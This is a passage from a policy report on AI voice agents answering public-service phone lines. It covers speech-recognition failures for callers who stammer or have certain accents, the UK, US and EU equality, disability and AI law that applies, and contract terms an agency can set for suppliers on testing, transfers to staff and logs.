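Laboratory tests provide almost no evidence about transfers. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, no task requires a transfer and the simulated callers never ask for one. No published trial on a public line seems to have measured whether bypass lists, limits on repeats, automatic transfers or call-backs reduce the number of people who give up, or narrow a gap between groups. An agency could run such a trial at little cost. For a month, its line could offer a transfer to a person after one failed answer on a random half of calls and after three on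 the rest. Staff would then compare, by area and benefit type, how many callers in each half hung up and how many still needed help a week later.

### A way in without the phone or the internet

Some people won't get through on any automated line, however well an agency designs it. NHS England's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions*, a policy statement for GP practices, advises keeping other contact routes open for disabled patients and for those with language barriers or little confidence with technology. It also asks practices to plan for the system breaking down.

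NHS England's *General Practice Inclusive Access Routes* describes a pilot that promoted three ways to contact a surgery: by phone, in person or through an online form. A patient who can't use the phone line and has no internet has to go in person, which makes the front desk essential. A practice could put all requests into one list and sort them by medical need, however they arrived, rather than end same-day bookings at the front desk, as one South Yorkshire surgery did.

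An office visit is no use to someone who is housebound or lives far away. Agencies can also accept letters, let a trusted relative or advice worker act for the caller, and arrange home visits for the few who need them.

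## Legal duties and purchasing requirements

No general law in the UK, the US or the EU sets a maximum error rate for an automated phone line. The legal remedies available to misheard callers depend on why the software mishears them, and some callers have none.

### British equality law

The Equality Act 2010 applies in England, Wales and Scotland, and its strongest rule for phone lines is the duty to make reasonable adjustments. If the way a service works puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, the provider must take reasonable steps to avoid it, at its own expense. "Substantial" means only more than minor or trivial. Providers must also plan for disabled people in general, without waiting for a complaint. A benefits office that buys a voice agent should therefore expect callers who stammer and set a longer silence limit for them. Cost affects which adjustments are reasonable,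 and this one is inexpensive.

Callers who aren't disabled would usually have to claim indirect discrimination. This occurs when an organisation applies a practice to everyone, the practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation can't justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The protected characteristics include age, disability and race, which covers nationality and ethnic or national origins. Accent, dialect and social class aren't protected characteristics.

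A caller who sues has to show that a group is at a disadvantage, and few callers have data on anyone but themselves. An agency that avoids measuring disparities to protect itself from such claims risks breaching the public sector equality duty. The duty requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity, which includes making reasonable enquiries. It governs how they make decisions and doesn't guarantee a result, so a body can comply even if its phone line works less well for some groups.

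In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had breached the duty by using facial recognition software without taking reasonable steps to check it for racial or sex bias. Nobody had proved that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this didn't relieve the police of their duty. The same reasoning should apply to a council that buys speech recognition, though no court seems to have applied it to a phone line.

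Public bodies that check for bias don't always publish the results. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, complained that DWP had analysed the fairness of a model that screens requests for benefit advances but had not published the results. DWP said only that the results raised no immediate concerns, and argued that publishing the details would help fraudsters. That argument would be much weaker for error rates by accent.

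The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a government policy rather than an Act, requires central departments and some other national bodies to publish records of algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions. Publication is optional for councils and GP surgeries. The policy doesn't require results by group, so DWP could publish a record of its benefits line that gives a 97% success rate without defining success.

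### The NHS standard

The Accessible Information Standard covers the NHS and publicly funded adult social care in England. NHS England's *Accessible Information Standard requirements* sets out six steps: identify, record, flag, share, meet and review the communication needs of disabled people. NHS England's implementation guidance, *Accessible Information Standard*, tells services to offer each of these people at least one contact method they can use, and warns that a single method for every patient is unlikely to be enough. A surgery that patients can reach only through a voice agent would therefore not meet the guidance for any disabled patient the software can't understand.

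Few patients know that bypass lists exist, so when a surgery flags on a patient's record that her speech is hard to understand on the phone, it could also add her number to the list. Under the guidance, staff should record what the person needs and not just the condition, so "Connect her calls to reception" is a better entry than "had a stroke".

The standard's legal force remains unclear. The Next Web described it as an obligation on GP practices since 2016, and the 2025 version uses the word "must" in dozens of requirements. But organisations only have to "have regard" to the standard as a whole, which usually means they can depart from it for a good reason. *What is the NHS England Accessible Information Standard?*, by the sight loss charity RNIB, says the standard is still not mandatory and asks ministers to make it so under the Health and Care Act 2022. *Accessible Information Standards*,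 by VODG, a group of voluntary disability organisations, says NHS England has called for evidence on this.

Compliance has been poor. RNIB reports that after five years only 11% of the patients covered had equitable access to the NHS, and that one in three providers didn't know of the standard or weren't sure it existed. NHS England expects organisations to be ready by March 2027 to publish their compliance with the new version every year.

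The standard applies only to needs that arise from disability. It excludes people who need another spoken language or have low literacy, so it doesn't cover a patient whose only difficulty is that the software can't recognise speech in a Barnsley accent.

### US disability law

Disability law is also the strongest basis for a claim in the United States. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state and local government. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers federal agencies, such as SSA, and organisations that receive federal money. Both require communication with disabled people to be as effective as communication with others.

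One ADA regulation specifically mentions automated phone systems. Its current text, in eCFR's *§ 35.161 Telecommunications*, requires these systems to provide effective real-time communication with people who use auxiliary aids, including text telephones and relay services. In a relay service, a person or program passes messages between the caller and the automated system. The Code of Federal Regulations contains the same rule for bodies funded by the federal health department.

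The Department of Justice said it wanted automated phone systems to work for people who use relay services, text telephones and other assistive technology. A caller who stammers and speaks directly to the software without such technology would probably have to rely on the general duty of effective communication, or on a separate duty to make reasonable modifications to the service.

### National origin and the 2025 language changes

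Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. For decades, agencies' regulations also banned practices that had a discriminatory effect, whatever the intention. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court ruled that individuals couldn't sue under those regulations. A caller misheard by a speech system could still ask the agency that funded the service to act.

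Title VI claims based on discriminatory effects are now largely unavailable. The Department of Justice (2025) removed the effects test from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025. The Department of Labor did the same from 2 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026), and HHS, the federal health department, followed later that month. *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, by LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, concludes that people with such claims effectively have no recourse under Title VI.

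HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. A gap in accuracy between accents would rarely be enough to prove intent, because the Supreme Court has defined intent as acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. An agency that knew its phone system misrecognized Vietnamese callers' speech and kept it to save money would probably be acting "in spite of" the harm.

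In March 2025 an executive order made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order that had told federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. The Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), a memo from the Attorney General, then encouraged agencies to consider English-only services where the law allows. The department had already withdrawn its 2002 guidance on language access for the bodies it funds. The Department of Homeland Security withdrew its own guidance in July 2026, according to its *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026).

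Much of the law remained in force:

- The executive order doesn't require any agency to stop offering a service in another language.
- The order and memo are directed at federal agencies. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out that they don't change the duties of states, hospitals and others that receive federal money.
- Title VI still bans intentional discrimination. The memo accepts that language can serve as a proxy for national origin, though it regards such cases as rare.
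- Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act still bans national-origin discrimination in health programmes. In June 2026 HHS said the core protections in its rule remained after a court struck down part of it.
- The memo leaves the duty to communicate effectively with disabled people in place.

Lawyers and politicians disagree about how much protection Title VI gives people with limited English. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled for Chinese-speaking pupils whose school had given them no help with English. The memo describes the case as overruled, but three members of Congress call this false (Chu, Meng and Vargas, 2025). In *Sandoval*, the Supreme Court said it had since rejected *Lau*'s reading of Title VI as banning unintentional discrimination. That supports the memo on the point most relevant to a speech recogniser, even if the court never formally overturned the result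 in *Lau*.

Language access rules would do little for many people with foreign accents, because they speak fluent English and don't need an interpreter. For example, an automated phone line could still misrecognize the speech of a fluent English speaker who grew up in Vietnam. The memo also encourages agencies to consider using AI to communicate with people who have limited English, which could make more of them dependent on speech recognition.

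### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties, such as testing, logging and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. A system's class depends on its intended use, so two phone lines with the same speech recogniser can fall into different classes.

| Use of the phone system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Classifying emergency calls or deciding which gets an ambulance first | Yes |
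| Emergency patient triage | Yes |
| Assessing whether someone is entitled to a public benefit or service | Generally yes |
| Routing calls, giving payment dates or booking routine appointments | Generally no |

A line like the one Jean called would probably fall in the last row because it doesn't decide who is entitled to Pension Credit. The Act's categories therefore don't account for the main risk in her call, which is that she never reaches the people who decide.

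The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that this group includes systems used for access to essential services. Cooley also lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date appears in an article about systems already on the market, so an agency buying a new one shouldn't count on the extra time.

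*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that the delay doesn't cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It lets callers know why they are having trouble but doesn't give them a way to avoid it.

The amendments may help auditors. Cooley reports that they let organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The permission also covers systems that aren't high-risk. An EU agency therefore has less reason to claim that privacy law prevents it from testing how well its phone line works for different groups.

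### Three callers

Suppose three people fail the same identity check because the software mishears their postcodes. Daniel stammers. Linh grew up in Vietnam and speaks fluent English with a Vietnamese accent. Jean has a Bradford accent.

| Caller | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Strong claim for reasonable adjustments | Strong claim under disability law | Depends largely on national disability law |
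| Linh | Possible claim for indirect race discrimination | Weak claim without proof of intent | Possible claim for indirect ethnic discrimination |
| Jean | No claim based on accent, but possibly one based on age | No claim for a regional accent alone | Usually no claim based on accent |

Daniel has to show that his stammer has a substantial and long-term effect on everyday activities. In Britain, "long-term" means that the effect has lasted, or is likely to last, at least a year. He can ask for an adjustment, such as more time, keypad entry or a direct route to staff, because the phone line cut him off. He doesn't need an error rate for everyone who stammers. If the line is at a GP surgery in England, the NHS standard also supports his request.

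For her British claim, Linh would need to show that the line disadvantages people of her national or ethnic origin as a group. Research on Vietnamese accents would help, since they had the widest gap in one comparison of speech recognisers. The agency could reply that no better product existed or that callers like her could easily reach staff. In the EU, the Race Equality Directive of 2000 bans indirect discrimination by ethnic origin in public services and social security. In the US, she would usually have to prove intentional discrimination. A Black American whose dialect the software transcribes incorrectly faces the same obstacle, even though the evidence of a gap is much stronger.

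Jean may have no claim, because coming from Yorkshire is not a protected characteristic. A Scottish caller is in a slightly better position. In *BBC Scotland v Souster* (2000), a rugby presenter said he had lost his job because he was English, and a Scottish court accepted that English and Scottish people can have different national origins. A Glaswegian could therefore argue that a UK-wide line discriminates against Scots, but would have to show that it puts them at a disadvantage, and the NatWest results would offer little support for that.

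Jean could also claim indirect age discrimination, without mentioning Bradford, if the line failed far more pensioners than younger adults. She would need results by age, which the agency may never have collected. In practice, she is more likely to benefit from Daniel's rights than her own. An agency can avoid asking who is disabled by giving every caller extra time and a key to press for staff, and Jean would then have both.

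### Cases so far

No court seems to have decided whether it is unlawful for a public phone line's speech recognition to be less accurate for some accents. The most similar disputes involve disability and private companies.

*When IVRs Discriminate*, a column in the trade magazine Speech Technology, describes a US case about the automated phone menu of the telecoms company AT&T. Callers had once been able to press keys instead of speaking. The columnist argues that the case shows how courts let businesses discriminate against people with speech disabilities. In *Laws Protecting People with Disabilities Won't Work if They're Not Applied*, also in Speech Technology, a judge tells a plaintiff who had trouble with a voice menu, "you seem to be talking to me just fine." A human listener can understand speech that a machine cannot recognize, so the remark is poor evidence of whether the menu worked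 for the plaintiff. Callers who bring such a claim should record their failed attempts.

A newer dispute concerns speech recognition directly. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brought its *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) on behalf of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who was turned down for promotion at the software company Intuit after an automated video interview. She alleges disability and race discrimination, partly because HireVue's interview system was unlikely to recognise her deaf accent accurately. Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reports that the ACLU filed claims with state and federal agencies. Both companies rejected the allegations, and no ruling seems to have followed.

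*Fragante v. Honolulu* (1989) suggests how a US court might treat accent. A man with a Filipino accent was turned down for a clerk's job at a vehicle licensing office because the interviewers found him hard to understand. The appeals court accepted that accent and national origin are closely linked, but ruled for the city because the job required clear speech. The city's defence would be harder to use against a caller with the same accent, who needs only to be understood well enough to get a service.

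### Proposals for a right to reach a person

Current measures to give people a right to speak to a person deal mainly with businesses. In the US, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would require companies to disclose the use of AI and transfer customers to a person in the US on request. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

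A Spanish customer service law published in December 2025 gives customers of large companies and essential suppliers, such as electricity and water companies, the right to speak to a person. It gave companies a year to adapt. Since June 2026, an EU directive has let people buying financial services online ask for a person when the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. Neither measure covers calls to a benefits office.

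British data protection law gives people a right to human intervention after a significant, fully automated decision. Transferring a caller to the wrong place may not count as such a decision, however much it harms the caller. The proposal to make the NHS standard mandatory comes closer to a right to a usable phone line, but it would protect only disabled people using health and social care in England.

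### Requirements for the contract

A contract can protect Jean even where equality law doesn't, because an agency can set a standard for any group it serves. The agency should make its main requirements mandatory for every bid. Otherwise, under a scoring formula like DWP's, a cheap bid could win despite poor recognition of local accents.

The contract should require the supplier to report completion rates for named groups of the agency's own callers, on the agency's own phone line. This prevents the supplier from relying on a national average or a benchmark of American voices. The supplier could still technically comply by testing a few well-spoken employees from Bradford, or by leaving out callers who hung up. The agency or an independent tester should therefore choose the callers, and the rates should include every call that was started.

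**A maximum gap** stops a good average from hiding a badly served group. The contract also needs a minimum completion rate, or a supplier could comply by serving everyone badly. It can require the whole 95% interval for the gap to stay below the limit, so that a supplier can't pass by testing too few people to find a significant gap.

Suppose the limit is 10 points, and the line completes 90% of other pensioners' calls and 86% of Bradford pensioners' calls. With five calls per person and the correlation assumed in the audit example, the results would be:

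| Speakers per group | Measured gap | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 points | −4 to 12 points | Fail |
| 200 | 4 points | 0 to 8 points | Pass |

The supplier now has a reason to pay for a larger test, whereas a rule based on statistical significance would reward a smaller one.

To prevent endless repetition, the contract can require the phone system to ask a new question after one failed answer, offer a person after two, and provide a key that always reaches staff. A supplier could count an answer as failed only when the confidence score is low, so the contract should also count an answer as failed when the caller rejects what the system read back. It should count a transfer only when a member of staff answers, so that the supplier can't meet the requirement by sending callers to voicemail or a closed office. The supplier can't do this unless the agency provides enough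 staff.

**Access to logs** lets the agency settle disputes over what a caller said. For each call it investigates, the agency needs the audio, transcript, confidence score, chosen intent, software version and outcome in a searchable format. Otherwise, a supplier could nominally comply by providing a dashboard of totals, or transcripts whose recordings it has already deleted. People in Britain generally have six months to bring an Equality Act claim about a service, but Emma's supplier keeps recordings for only 30 days by default. Keeping every recording for six months would be intrusive, so the contract could require this only for disputed calls and a random sample.

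GP surgeries have another reason to ask for call data. They must supply eight phone measures to a national collection, and NHS England warns that a surgery and its phone company may no longer be able to see total call volumes once a voice agent answers calls first.

**Retesting after each update** prevents an agency from approving one model and then running another. A supplier could avoid the test by calling a change "configuration", or by not mentioning that the company that supplies its recogniser had replaced the model. The contract should therefore define an update as any change to the model, its instructions, the silence limit or the confidence threshold, including changes by subcontractors. For each update, the supplier should give notice, pass the test on recordings it has never had, and keep the old version available in case the new one fails.

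**Switching off the voice agent.** An agency that finds a serious gap shouldn't have to wait out a notice period before switching off its voice agent, as Gordon House did with Emma. To be able to switch off quickly, the agency should keep control of its phone number, keep enough staff to answer calls, and be able to send all calls to them the same day. It should also pay nothing for the voice agent while it is off. NHS England advises surgeries to think carefully before moving their number to a voice agent's supplier. The agency should rehearse the switch at a busy time at least once a year, with the staff who would take the calls.
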